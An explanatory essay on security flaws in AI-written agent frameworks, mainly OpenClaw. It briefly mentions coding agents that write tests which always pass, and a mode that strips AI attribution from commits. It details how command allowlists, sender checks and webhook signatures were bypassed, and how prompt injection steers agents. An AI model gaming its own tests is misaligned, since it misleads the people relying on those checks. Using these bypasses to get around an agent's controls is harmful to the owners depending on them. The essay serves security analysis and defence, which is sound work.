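# Agent frameworks written quickly with AI, and the security flaws that follow

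## Agent frameworks, AI-written code and the argument to be tested

An agent framework is the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and connections to the outside world. The model itself only takes in and produces text, and the framework turns some of its output into actions, such as running a command or sending a message. Many programmers now build these frameworks with coding agents, AI systems such as Claude Code and Codex that write and change code in a repository largely by themselves and can produce it faster than anyone reads it. The worry is that frameworks built this way are insecure, and that this matters more than usual because an agent has real authority over somebody's computer.

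The main case is OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that connects a model to the user's files, browser, command line and messaging accounts. It first appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, counted 470 published notices of security flaws in it between 31 January and 15 April 2026.

### One message through the framework

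Suppose the owner of an OpenClaw agent asks it over Telegram to find last month's electricity bill in the downloads folder and report the total. The message first reaches a channel adapter, the code that handles one messaging platform. The adapter checks the sender against an allowlist (a list of the only senders permitted) and works out which conversation the message belongs to. OpenClaw had fifteen adapters when Suwansathit and colleagues studied it, each with its own version of the allowlist check.

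The adapter passes the message to the gateway. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes this as a single long-running process that holds all the messaging connections and authenticates every program and device that connects. By default, only programs on the same machine can reach it, but the owner can open it to a network.

Next the framework assembles the text that the model will read. Following the order in OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, it combines a base set of instructions, any installed skills (instruction files, often written by third parties), some context files and the earlier conversation with the new message. Prompt injection is possible because all of this reaches the model as text, and a model can treat outside text as instructions and act on it.

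The model can only access the downloads folder by producing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here, it requests a command to list files. The framework checks that the arguments have the right form. It carries out some requests itself, such as reading a file, and sends others through the gateway to a process that can run commands on the owner's machine.

According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, such a command runs only if the general policy and the allowlist of commands permit it and, where the settings require it, the owner approves. The strictest setting blocks every command on the host machine, and the loosest runs every command without asking. An intermediate automatic mode has a software reviewer check unlisted commands before any person does. The loosest setting is the default for a single trusted owner, according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*.

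The command then runs either in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach, or directly on the host. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the sandbox is optional, and the gateway stays outside it even when it is on. One setting, listed in OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, sandboxes every session except the main one. With the sandbox off, the agent's commands can freely access the owner's files. The output goes back to the model, which may call another tool to read the bill itself, and the answer eventually goes back through Telegram.

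Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, point out that every stage of this path runs with the same privileges as the whole agent, so no internal boundary contains a fault in one of them. An agent can be unsafe even when each part is sound, because the code connecting the parts can undo the protections they provide. For example, a sandbox doesn't help if the code that dispatches tool calls picks a file path outside it, and a model's refusal doesn't help if the parser drops it.

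### AI-assisted development and vibe coding

AI-assisted development is any programming in which AI writes part of the code, whether or not a person reads it. Vibe coding originally meant something narrower. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced the term in a post on X on 2 February 2025 (timestamp preserved by O'Toole, 2025, in *Word*). He described accepting every change, no longer reading the diffs (which show what each change alters) and pasting error messages back to the model without comment. He thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

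The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, defines vibe coding as building software with a language model "without reviewing the code it writes". Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, makes the same distinction and uses "agentic programming" for work in which the model writes all the code but the programmer still reviews it and cares about its structure. Usage has drifted, though, and Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, use "vibe coding" more broadly, for most software development by natural-language prompt, with any amount of human review.

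The narrow sense is the useful one for a question about security, because the broad sense leaves open whether anyone read the code. A record of approvals leaves that open too. Jha and colleagues grade coding tools on six levels of autonomy by what the human still approves, from each suggested line at the lowest level to only the governing policies at the highest. But someone who clicks "accept all" on every diff approves each change without reading it.

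Willison (2025) asked whether a single completed line, or a pasted three-line function for escaping HTML, would count, and concluded that the broad usage has no clear boundary. The narrow sense is easy to apply to these cases because anyone can read three lines. It is harder to apply when people check something other than the whole code.

A developer who reads only the security-relevant files, such as the login code and the permission check, is vibe coding the rest, so one project can contain both reviewed and vibe-coded files. But security-relevant files can be hard to identify. A skill loader looks like routine code, yet one of the failures that Zhang and colleagues describe is a loader that runs a skill's setup code before the permission check. Selective reading covers only the dangers the developer already had in mind. Experts are moving toward it too. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering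 are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) says he no longer reviews every line that coding agents write for his production software. He compares this to relying on another team's service and reading its code only when something breaks, and he worries that each success without review makes misplaced trust more likely later.

A team at StrongDM, a company that makes access-control software, tests its code thoroughly but never reads it. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives the team's rules, which forbid humans to write or review code. A coding agent that writes both the program and its tests can write tests that always pass. *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) explains how the team guards against this. It keeps scenarios, which describe what users should be able to do, outside the codebase, where the coding agents cannot see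 them. It runs thousands of these scenarios an hour against imitations of services such as Slack and Okta. This is vibe coding by the definition, but the code is plainly being checked. A scenario can even require the software to turn a stranger away, though somebody has to think of that case first. Because a security flaw is often extra behavior that leaves all the wanted behavior intact, the scenarios can miss it.

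Having a second AI review the first one's code is still vibe coding, because the person hasn't read any of it. The second reviewer adds more if it misses different flaws from the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40 of every 100 flaws. If their misses are independent, 16 flaws get past both, compared with 40 if they miss the same ones. A separate worry is who is responsible for the result. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) treats StrongDM's rules as inverting how people assign responsibility for what software does.

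Code is vibe-coded if no person read it, but its security depends on whether anything caught its flaws.

### Code quality is not security

Code quality concerns how easily people or coding agents can understand and change a program. Duplication and needless complexity lower it. Security concerns whether the program lets someone do things it was meant to prevent.

Poor code quality can be harmless. If a personal tool has the same date-formatting function copied into nine places, changing the format is a nuisance and one copy will probably get forgotten, but no outsider gains anything.

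On 31 March 2026, Anthropic published a version of Claude Code that included a debugging file containing roughly 512,000 lines of the product's original source. Xie (2026), in *VibeGuard*, traces the leak to a packaging rule that failed to exclude the file, not to an error in the application code. Xie also describes Claude Code as largely vibe-coded, based on its development lead's statement that Claude Code had written all of his contributions. That statement does not show whether anyone reviewed the code.

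The two properties affect each other. When fifteen adapters each have their own sender check, a programmer who fixes one has to inspect the other fourteen. Missing one can leave a known security hole open, which is more serious than the extra time needed to maintain a duplicated date format.

### Vulnerabilities and how people count them

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software was meant to prevent. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) formally defines it as an instance of one or more weaknesses that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under the same rules, behavior with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, which excludes the nine date functions.

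A weakness class, or CWE, is a general kind of error, and a vulnerability is one instance of it. Zhang and colleagues give two classes that fit agent frameworks. CWE-94, code injection, applies to a parser that executes an argument the model supplied. CWE-502 applies to a skill loader that unpacks untrusted data in a way that can run code.

An advisory is a published notice of a vulnerability. A typical example is OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, which concerns a guard meant to stop the agent from rewriting its own gateway's settings. The guard used a denylist, so the agent could change any setting that the programmers had not thought to forbid. Version 2026.4.23 fixed the flaw by letting the agent change only a short list of settings. The advisory lists the fixed version, the code change that made the repair and a severity of "high".

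Many advisories, but not all, also receive a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue so that everyone can refer to it the same way. An organization authorized by the CVE Program, often the software's own supplier, assigns the number.

The severity score runs from 0 to 10. In the current version of the scoring system, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and scores of 9.0 or higher "critical". The base score measures the severity of the flaw itself. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns against treating it as a measure of risk, which also depends on where the software runs and who is attacking it.

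Counts of vulnerabilities depend on counting conventions and on what a project promised. Under the CVE rules, assigners should consider whether flaws can be fixed independently, so one mistake copied into several adapters may count several times. OpenClaw runs commands without asking the owner by default, and because this is documented, its maintainers do not regard it as a vulnerability by itself. They also close reports of prompt injection that bypasses no policy, authentication or sandbox. Under the CVE rules, insecure defaults should generally count, but an exception is allowed for those that are well documented and widely known. An agent can therefore seriously harm its owner without increasing the number of recorded vulnerabilities.

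### Five premises and a formula

The case against building agent frameworks this way can be set out as five premises:

1. AI writes much of the code in agent frameworks.
2. AI-written code has more flaws per line than human-written code.
3. Checking does not keep pace with the code.
4. This way of working caused the flaws that people have found in the frameworks.
5. Such flaws make deployed agents less safe.

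Some simple bookkeeping connects the first three:

new flaws released = lines written × flaws per line × share not caught before release

Premise 2 is about the middle factor and premise 3 about the last. How much premise 2 matters depends on premise 1. If AI code had twice the flaw rate of human code, a project's average flaw rate would rise by 10% if AI code made up a tenth of the project and by 90% if it made up nine tenths. Coding agents also increase the first factor directly, by letting people write more code.

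That last effect can outweigh the others. Willison (2026) describes a programmer going from 200 lines of code a day to 2,000. The table uses those two figures, and its other numbers are invented.

| Situation | Lines a day | Flaws per 1,000 lines | Share not caught | New flaws released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pace | 200 | 1 | 20% | one every 25 days |
| AI pace, cleaner code | 2,000 | 0.5 | 20% | one every 5 days |
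| AI pace, cleaner code, overstretched checking | 2,000 | 0.5 | 40% | one every 2.5 days |
| AI pace, worse code, very strong checking | 2,000 | 2 | 1% | one every 25 days |

In the second row, premise 2 is false because the AI's code has half as many flaws per line, yet the project still releases five times as many flaws as before. In the last row, premise 2 is true, and the number of flaws released is unchanged only because checking catches 99% of flaws. A higher or lower rate of flaws per line is therefore not enough to show whether a project releases more flaws overall.

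The formula is crude. Its factors are not independent, because a reviewer who faces ten times the code will probably read each line less carefully. Counting flaws per line can also mislead. If a model writes twice as many lines for the same feature, with the same number of flaws, its flaws per line halve but the code is no safer. Lines are also a poor measure of flaws that consist of missing code, such as the missing exclusion rule that caused the Claude Code leak.

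Premise 4 is a causal claim, and it could be false even if the first three premises are true. People in a hurry might have made the same mistakes writing code by hand, or the flaws might come from a design that a person chose. Counting advisories can't settle this, because the number depends on how many people looked for flaws as well as how many flaws there were. OpenClaw drew more than 200,000 stars (users' bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub) within weeks of its relaunch in January 2026, and Suwansathit and colleagues note that this made it an unusually visible target for security researchers.

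The formula does not cover premise 5, because that premise concerns the effects of a flaw after release. A broken sender check harms nobody in an adapter that the owner never switched on, but in the Telegram adapter from the earlier example it could let a stranger give orders to an agent that runs commands without asking for approval.

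## How much of the frameworks' code AI writes, and how this is known

Premise 1 is that AI writes much of the code in agent frameworks. For OpenClaw, the evidence comes mainly from its creator, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, who has described at length in interviews how he works.

### How Steinberger built OpenClaw

Steinberger spent 13 years building PSPDFKit, a toolkit for displaying PDF files, then sold his shares and stopped programming for about three years. He started again in April 2025, using Claude Code. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he says he made the first version of OpenClaw in an hour that November. That version passed each incoming WhatsApp message to Claude Code and sent back the answer.

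Willison (2026) dates OpenClaw's first commit (a recorded change to the code) to 25 November 2025 and reports 10,000 commits from 600 contributors by mid-February. Steinberger agreed with Fridman that he was mostly a one-man team, running between four and ten coding agents at once. He did not dispute Fridman's figure of 6,600 commits in January alone. That figure may include other projects, since Wallstreetcn's *The Father of OpenClaw* (2026) credits him with submitting code 90,000 times in a year, far more than the total number of commits to OpenClaw at that point. Whichever projects they belong to, reading 6,600 commits in a month for three minutes each would take more than ten hours a day.

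He says "I ship code unread" in the Versolexis transcript of his interview with The Pragmatic Engineer, *The creator of Clawd* (2026), which is subtitled "I ship code I don't read". He also says that he no longer writes code himself, and that he acts as the architect and leaves line-by-line understanding to Codex. On the day of the interview, he was trying to merge a 15,000-line change that moved the whole project to a plugin design. He had worked on its structure but had not read all of it.

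The 600 contributors did not necessarily write much of the code by hand either. Steinberger says he uses his own agent to rewrite every pull request (a proposed code change). He asks contributors for their prompts and reads those more than the code. He complains that the quality of pull requests has fallen because people vibe-code them.

But he says he skips only some of the code. "I don't read the boring parts of code," he told Fridman, in a passage that StationLM's *OpenClaw* (2026) quotes, and he explained that most software just moves data from one shape to another. According to a secondhand summary by VibecodedThis, he reads code that touches the database or contains business logic. He also watches code scroll past as the agents write it and notices when it looks messy or takes longer than he expected.

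But he describes OpenClaw as mostly the boring kind of code. It takes text from a model, saves it to disk and sends it on to WhatsApp, Slack or Signal, which he calls "a lot of plumbing". The parts he skips could therefore be most of the project, and some of them matter for security. For example, a channel adapter is plumbing, but it includes the allowlist check.

His second qualification is that the agents must test their own work, which he calls closing the loop. When the Mac app could not find a remote gateway, he told the agent to build a small debugging program that ran the same code, then keep trying until it worked. After an hour the agent reported a timing bug and a wrong setting. Steinberger saw no need to look at the fix, because he trusted the test. He also runs the full set of automatic checks on his own machine before merging. Like StrongDM's scenarios, these checks can miss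 unwanted behavior. The gateway test would pass even if a stranger's device could connect too.

Steinberger prefers the term "agentic engineering" and says he switches to vibe coding only after 3 a.m. But under the narrow definition of vibe coding, all the files he didn't read are vibe-coded.

AI may have written nearly all of the code, but some of the security decisions were clearly his own. In January he put his agent, which had full access to his computer, on a public Discord server before he had built a sandbox. For protection, he relied only on a prompt telling the agent to listen to nobody but him.

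### Claude Code

Claude Code is also an agent framework, since it lets a model edit files and run commands. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, told Lenny's Podcast (2026) that it writes all of his code and that he had not edited a line by hand since November. He ships 10 to 30 pull requests a day. A summary of another interview, The Pragmatic Engineer's *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny* (2026), mentions engineers who ship 20 to 30 a day without writing code by hand.

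Cherny is in a good position to know how he works, but his employer sells the product he is praising. His statement covers only his own contributions over a few months, not the whole program, which is older than that and has other developers. Outsiders cannot calculate AI's share of the whole program because the code is proprietary. The source files leaked in March 2026, but they don't record who or what wrote each line.

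### Traces in a project's history

Open-source projects publish their history as commits, each of which records an author's name and email address, a message and the changed lines. This format doesn't show whether a person or a program wrote the lines, so researchers look for authorship traces, the marks that AI tools leave behind. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace, then checked 495 detections by hand. The table gives the results for their latest data, which run to April 2026.

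| Trace | Example | Detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account listed as the author | OpenHands | 100% |
| Text in the commit message | A co-author line naming Claude | 90.5% |
| Suffix on the author's name | "(aider)" | 86.8% |
| Configuration file | CLAUDE.md | 92% |

A configuration file shows only that somebody prepared the project for a tool. Of the 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file, 63.6% also had a commit with a Claude trace. The rest may have used Claude without leaving a trace. A co-author line doesn't prove that AI wrote most of a commit, since people sometimes add the line to commits they mostly wrote themselves. This was true of only 7 of the 146 correct detections in the hand-checked sample.

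The number of commits they found varies enormously by tool:

| Tool | Data to autumn 2025 | December 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot coding agent (GitHub) | 1,127,201 | not given |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 850,157 | 886,122 |
| Replit | 312,705 | 314,779 |
| Devin | 215,998 | 98,493 |
| Jules (Google) | 209,911 | 215,804 |
| Aider | 195,029 | 196,132 |
| OpenHands | 20,863 | 25,676 |
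| Codex (OpenAI) | 843 | 731 |

In projects with at least one such commit, AI tools accounted for at least 1.6% of commits in December 2025 and at least 6.7% in March 2026, excluding commits by conventional bots. Khosravani and Mockus combined methods to find Claude Code commits in the earlier data, and they do not know how many they still missed. Searching for the bot account alone would have found only 3.3% of the commits they identified.

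The Codex row shows how large the gap can be. The census found 731 Codex commits in five months across all its projects (right-hand column), while a separate dataset contains 814,522 Codex pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Khosravani and Mockus explain that projects usually accept these by squash merging, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one and erases the tool's name. Steinberger, who relies mainly on Codex, made about 6,600 commits to OpenClaw in January alone. If Codex wrote most of those, the census missed nearly all of them.

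Commit counts are also an imperfect measure of how much code AI writes. In a small sample from the same projects, the median OpenHands commit added 52 lines and the median human commit added 28. If that ratio held generally, AI's share of new lines would be higher than its share of commits.

Developers can also remove the traces deliberately. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text and that Cursor lets them switch it off. The default for naming Copilot as co-author in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor changed in three consecutive releases, so a rise or fall in commits crediting Copilot could reflect a new default rather than a change in use. Xie describes an "undercover mode" in Claude Code that strips AI attribution from commits.

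When AI use leaves no trace in the commits, a dispute over who wrote the code may be impossible to settle. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated. The contributor replied that they had used AI only for autocompletion, and nothing in the commits could show who was right. Missing traces also affect any study that depends on them, including Khosravani and Mockus's comparison of how often bug fixes follow AI and human commits, and studies that attribute vulnerabilities to AI tools.

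### Inferring authorship from style

Several researchers have tried to recognize AI-written changes without relying on signatures. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from five coding agents. It identified the right agent with an F1 score of 97.2%, a measure that penalizes both wrong answers and missed cases. But every pull request in the data came from an agent, so the score doesn't measure how well the classifier can tell AI-written changes from human ones.

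*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) included 6,618 pull requests labeled "human" and distinguished them from AI agents' pull requests with an F1 score of 0.89. At least 5% of the "human" pull requests openly mentioned an AI agent, so the labels were not entirely reliable.

The added code alone gave a score of 0.59 for telling the agents apart, while descriptions and commit messages together gave 0.89. Removing explicit marks such as tool names and co-author lines lowered the overall score on text only slightly, from 0.973 to 0.947, but the score for Claude Code fell from 0.717 to 0.446. This makes unsigned work harder to trace, because Claude Code usually commits under the developer's own name and a co-author line is often the only mark it leaves.

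Horikawa and colleagues tested a harder and more realistic version of the problem. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, removed the signatures, and trained detectors to distinguish AI commits from recent human ones. On repositories not used in training, the best detector scored a randomly chosen AI commit higher than a randomly chosen human one about 86% of the time.

The detector is less reliable at flagging individual commits than that suggests. AI commits made up only 5.9% of the test data, or about 59 in every 1,000. At the chosen threshold, the detector would flag about 88 of those 1,000 commits, 29 labeled AI and 59 labeled human, and miss the other 30 AI commits. Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, though nobody knows how many, because "human" here means only that the commit had no recognized AI signature.

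The detectors relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month, the best detector identified the Claude Code commit only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A developer who tells the agent to write short messages would remove much of the evidence. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, a more capable model with no training for the task, did only about as well as the trained detectors on a smaller sample.

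A detector trained on some agents may also fail on others. The best one did little better than chance on Claude Code commits when its training data contained none. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detector scores can help decide which commits to review first but cannot replace a record of AI use made when the code is written. These methods could not supply a trustworthy percentage of AI-written code for a framework whose developers leave no traces of AI use and give no interviews.

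### Other frameworks

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, is a partial exception because it has its own bot account and its developers use it on their own code. Khosravani and Mockus found 299 commits by that account in a copy of the main OpenHands repository. The copy had 8,096 commits in total in the six months after the first of these, so the traceable share was below 4%. The share was about 10% in openhands-aci and 19% in oh-monitor, two smaller repositories from the same organization. These shares leave out code written with any other AI tools, but they are far below the share in Steinberger's account of OpenClaw.

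Neither of the two large commit studies gives a figure for AI-written code in LangChain, AutoGen or CrewAI, three widely used frameworks. Khosravani and Mockus report totals by coding tool, with only a few projects as examples. Horikawa and colleagues included only repositories created before the end of March 2020, which excludes all three frameworks and OpenClaw. Figures are also missing for tool servers, the programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. As a related example, Steinberger built small command-line programs so that his agent could control his lights, music and bed. He says AI now lets him build such programs in Go, a language he is bad at.

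Premise 1 is well supported for OpenClaw and for Cherny's part of Claude Code, but most other frameworks have not been measured. Premise 2 therefore matters much more for OpenClaw than for a framework in which AI wrote only a few percent of the code.

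## What was wrong in OpenClaw's code

OpenClaw's advisories document the flaws in its code in detail. In most of the flaws that researchers have described closely, the framework did not properly check who was making a request or exactly what they were requesting.

### The 470 advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 470 advisories into ten attack surfaces, the parts of the framework through which someone could reach a flaw. They also defined six stages of an attack, from getting input into the system to doing damage, and marked the stages at which each surface matters. Five stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They added the sixth, context manipulation, which means changing what an agent does by changing the text its model reads. For a smaller number of flaws, they compared the code before and after the fix.

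The advisories appeared in three waves: 73 from 31 January to 16 February (about four a day), 150 in the rest of February (more than twelve a day), and 247 from March to 15 April (about five a day). The credits for the first wave suggest that many people were looking separately, although Suwansathit and colleagues call it a coordinated audit. Fort's own company, AISLE, found 15 of the 73 flaws published by mid-February, and the next contributor found nine, according to Fort's tally in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*. AISLE used an autonomous AI system, so AI sped up both the writing of OpenClaw's code and the discovery of its flaws.

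Many of the study's detailed counts come from an earlier snapshot of 190 advisories taken in February. The table gives both sets.

| Attack surface | February set | Full set to 15 April | Share of full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container (the sandbox's boundary) | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
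| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text the model reads | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | 0 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Model provider | 0 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Messages between agents | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

The gateway also had the largest number of serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. The command policy had the most advisories in February but had dropped to third by April, even though its count had grown by 31. Rankings like these partly reflect which parts of the code researchers happened to examine next.

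Only 11 advisories concern the text that the model reads, even though prompt injection is probably the best-known danger of agents. The maintainers don't count prompt injection by itself as a vulnerability, so the low number doesn't mean that it is rare in OpenClaw.

### Why the totals disagree

The 470 advisories cover only the reports that the project accepted. According to Steinberger's post on OpenClaw's website, people filed 1,309 reports on GitHub between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The project published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. It published only 14 of the 109 reports labeled critical. Some of the rejected reports essentially described the agent's intended ability to run commands as a flaw. But the maintainers judge reports against their own stated promises for OpenClaw, and they would have had to accept more reports if they had promised more.

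The latest count of published advisories is 602, which Zhang and colleagues downloaded from GitHub for the period to 15 May. New ones were still appearing at more than four a day, about a third of the late-February rate. Trackers with later figures count CVE numbers instead, and their totals differ: vuln.today listed 695, with entries up to 30 September 2026, and stack.watch listed 638, with entries up to 26 September.

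The totals differ partly because trackers count different products under OpenClaw's name. The total on vuln.today includes flaws in a separate Windows program and in ClawHub, the registry where people publish skills. On stack.watch, 608 of the 638 flaws belong to OpenClaw itself, and some plugins are listed as separate products. Gooding (2026), in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking*, points out that the project's earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, also affect where databases file its flaws.

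Many advisories also had no CVE number at first. According to Gooding, the security company VulnCheck listed 170 of these and asked to take them on in bulk. MITRE, which oversees this part of the CVE system, refused because the procedure is for individual vulnerabilities, not a whole supplier. An OpenClaw maintainer had already told VulnCheck that the GitHub advisories were enough. Companies whose security tools look only for CVE numbers could therefore miss most of the flaws published by then.

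Duplicate advisories inflate the totals. GitLab's *GHSA-5f7h-p83x-5vc2* (2026) is a withdrawn copy of another OpenClaw advisory, and Corgea's list of 100 vulnerabilities includes entries titled "Duplicate Advisory". Even without duplicates, advisories and flaws don't match one to one. The security firm Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw in 2026 and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities across 27 private advisories, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarizes the project's announcement.

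Counts of advisories can differ widely. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) cites public trackers that listed just over 100 by April, when the project had already published more than 450. It notes that other tallies were larger because they used different rules for combining records. None of these totals is a count of unfixed flaws. Gooding reports that the engineer Jerry Gamblin, who used OpenClaw to build a tracker of its vulnerabilities, added the fixed versions after researchers warned that readers could mistake fixed flaws for unfixed ones.

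### Allowlists that accepted display names

Nextcloud Talk, a chat program that organizations run on their own servers, attaches a permanent account ID and a display name that users can change to each message. An OpenClaw owner who wanted the agent to obey only Alice would put "alice" on the allowlist. The adapter compared that entry with the sender's ID and, if it didn't match, with the display name. Anyone on the server who took the display name "alice" could therefore give the agent orders.

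The function that compared names had a separate result for senders who matched by name, which Suwansathit and colleagues take as evidence that the developers deliberately accepted names for convenience. The fix deleted both the name comparison and that result, so any other code that still expects a match by name will now fail an automatic check when a programmer builds the software.

OSV's *GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r* (2026) rates the flaw critical, at 9.3, while Fort rates it high. It affected only owners who had installed the Nextcloud Talk plugin, which is optional and installed separately, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-28474* (2026).

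The Telegram adapter had a similar flaw. Telegram gives every account a permanent number, and users can also choose a username, which they can later give up. OpenClaw accepted either one as identification. If Alice gave up her username and a stranger registered it, the stranger would get her access to the agent without the owner changing anything.

OpenClaw's automatic test for this behavior passed. It checked that a message from a listed username reached the agent once, and its title began "allows group messages from senders in allowFrom (by username)", where "allowFrom" is the setting that holds the allowlist. The programmers who fixed the flaw reversed the test to check that such a message never reaches the agent, and changed the title to begin "blocks group messages".

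This is a harder problem for AI-assisted development than a missing test. Steinberger relies on his coding agents to test their own work, and this test would have passed. A programmer who read the code could also have approved it, since it did what its developers wanted. To find the flaw, somebody had to ask whether a stranger could ever obtain a listed username.

Removing username matching also meant that existing allowlists of usernames would stop working, so the developers added a repair tool. It looks up the account number for each username on Telegram and saves that number in the settings instead. The tool can only find the account that currently holds the username, so if a username had already passed to someone else, the repair would make that person's access permanent.

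Suwansathit and colleagues attribute 13 of the 35 channel advisories in the February set to this kind of mistake. The affected adapters include Google Chat, Feishu, Discord, Matrix and iMessage. Each one used the readable name instead of the fixed identifier, although every platform's documentation explains the difference. The mistake remained elsewhere after it was fixed for senders. In April, GitLab recorded a Nextcloud Talk flaw in which the list of permitted chat rooms matched rooms by name, so two rooms with the same name could be confused.

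OpenClaw's voice-call extension also had a related flaw in how it checked identifiers. It compared phone numbers by their last digits and accepted callers with no number. Fort says an anonymous caller could therefore reach the agent and its tools, and rates the flaw's severity at 9.4.

### A command allowlist that judged text

OpenClaw's command allowlist is supposed to restrict which programs an agent can run. When the model requests a command, OpenClaw works out from the text which program it would start and checks whether that program is on the list. The shell, which carries out the command, then reads the same text by its own rules. If the two readings differ, OpenClaw can approve one command while the shell runs another.

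OpenClaw fixed three separately reported flaws of this kind between 22 and 24 February. Suwansathit and colleagues compared the code before and after each fix.

The simplest flaw involved line breaks. Inside double quotes, a shell deletes a backslash followed by a line break and joins the text on either side. OpenClaw's parser did not join the text, so it could miss a second command that appeared only once the text was joined. OpenClaw now rejects any command that contains this combination of backslash and line break.

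Another flaw involved BusyBox, a single program that contains many small tools, including a shell. Its first argument, the word after its name, determines which tool runs. When an owner chose to always allow a command, OpenClaw saved the location of the program that the command used. For a few wrappers (programs that mainly start other programs), OpenClaw could identify the program being started, but BusyBox was not one of them. An owner who approved one BusyBox shell command therefore also approved every later one. The developers had to write a new module to fix this, because the existing code could not represent a program that runs a different tool depending on its first argument.

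The last flaw involved abbreviated option names. Many command-line tools let users shorten an option's name as long as the meaning stays clear. OpenClaw blocked a risky option of a sorting tool by its full name but allowed the shortened name. It now expands shortened names before checking them and refuses options it doesn't recognize. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026050124* (2026) describes another flaw involving the same option. That flaw affected only owners who had themselves added the sorting tool to the list of safe programs.

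These flaws did little harm to owners who used OpenClaw's default settings, which already let the agent run every command without asking. They affected more cautious owners, who had turned on a restriction and believed it worked.

Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that the allowlist must account for what a command will do when it runs. One of their suggestions is to start approved programs directly, without a shell. This would remove the line-break problem but not the other two, because BusyBox itself selects which tool to run and the sorting tool interprets its own options.

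Later flaws support the view that the approach itself is fragile. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-27566* (2026), versions before 2026.2.22 failed to identify the commands inside some chains of wrappers. GCVE's *CVE-2026-42435* (2026) describes another failure to detect wrappers, which affected versions from 2026.2.22, the release that fixed the earlier flaw, until 2026.4.12. In September, vuln.today listed a similar flaw in OpenClaw's separate Windows program, which did not split combined commands properly and so did not check some parts against the owner's rules.

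The severity of such flaws is also uncertain. In the record for CVE-2026-27566, VulnCheck scores the flaw 7.1 and the NVD scores it 8.8, using the same version of the scoring system. VulnCheck judged that the flaw exposed no confidential data, while the NVD thought it could expose a great deal.

### Webhook checks that could be skipped

Some messaging services deliver messages by webhook. When someone writes to the agent, the service sends a web request to an address the owner has set up. Other people can also send requests to that address, so the service signs each of its requests using a secret it shares with the owner. The adapter should check the signature before it uses anything in the request.

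Sender allowlists depend on the adapter rejecting unsigned requests. If it accepts them, an attacker can forge a request with any sender ID, so matching on a user's permanent ID doesn't prevent impersonation.

In the February set, Suwansathit and colleagues found ten advisories about webhook checks. The adapter for Telnyx, a telephone service, did not check signatures. The Telegram adapter had a signature check but skipped it when it should not have. The adapter for Twilio, another telephone service, could exempt requests from its check if they appeared to come from the owner's own machine. This is convenient during testing, but many owners receive outside requests through a forwarding program on the same machine, which can make every request look local.

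The Twilio exception was a documented option, described as "less secure". Suwansathit and colleagues argue that the documentation should have called it incorrect, because it effectively turned the check off. The fix removed the exception.

OpenClaw Hunt's *Six New Critical Vulnerabilities Patched* (2026), which reports findings by the security company Endor Labs, lists severity scores of 7.5 for the Telnyx flaw and 6.5 for the Twilio flaw. Despite the title, none of its listed scores is in the critical range.

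The other 12 channel advisories in the February set concern adapters that leaked credentials or passed on unsafe content. For example, one adapter wrote a Telegram bot's secret token into a log file.

### No shared check

Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the channel flaws to OpenClaw's lack of common code for identifying who sent a message and verifying webhooks, and of a common rule for handling credentials. Each adapter handled these tasks separately, and many contained the same mistake. Fort reached a similar view of the flaws that AISLE found, describing them as different implementations of a single question, "is this caller authorized?"

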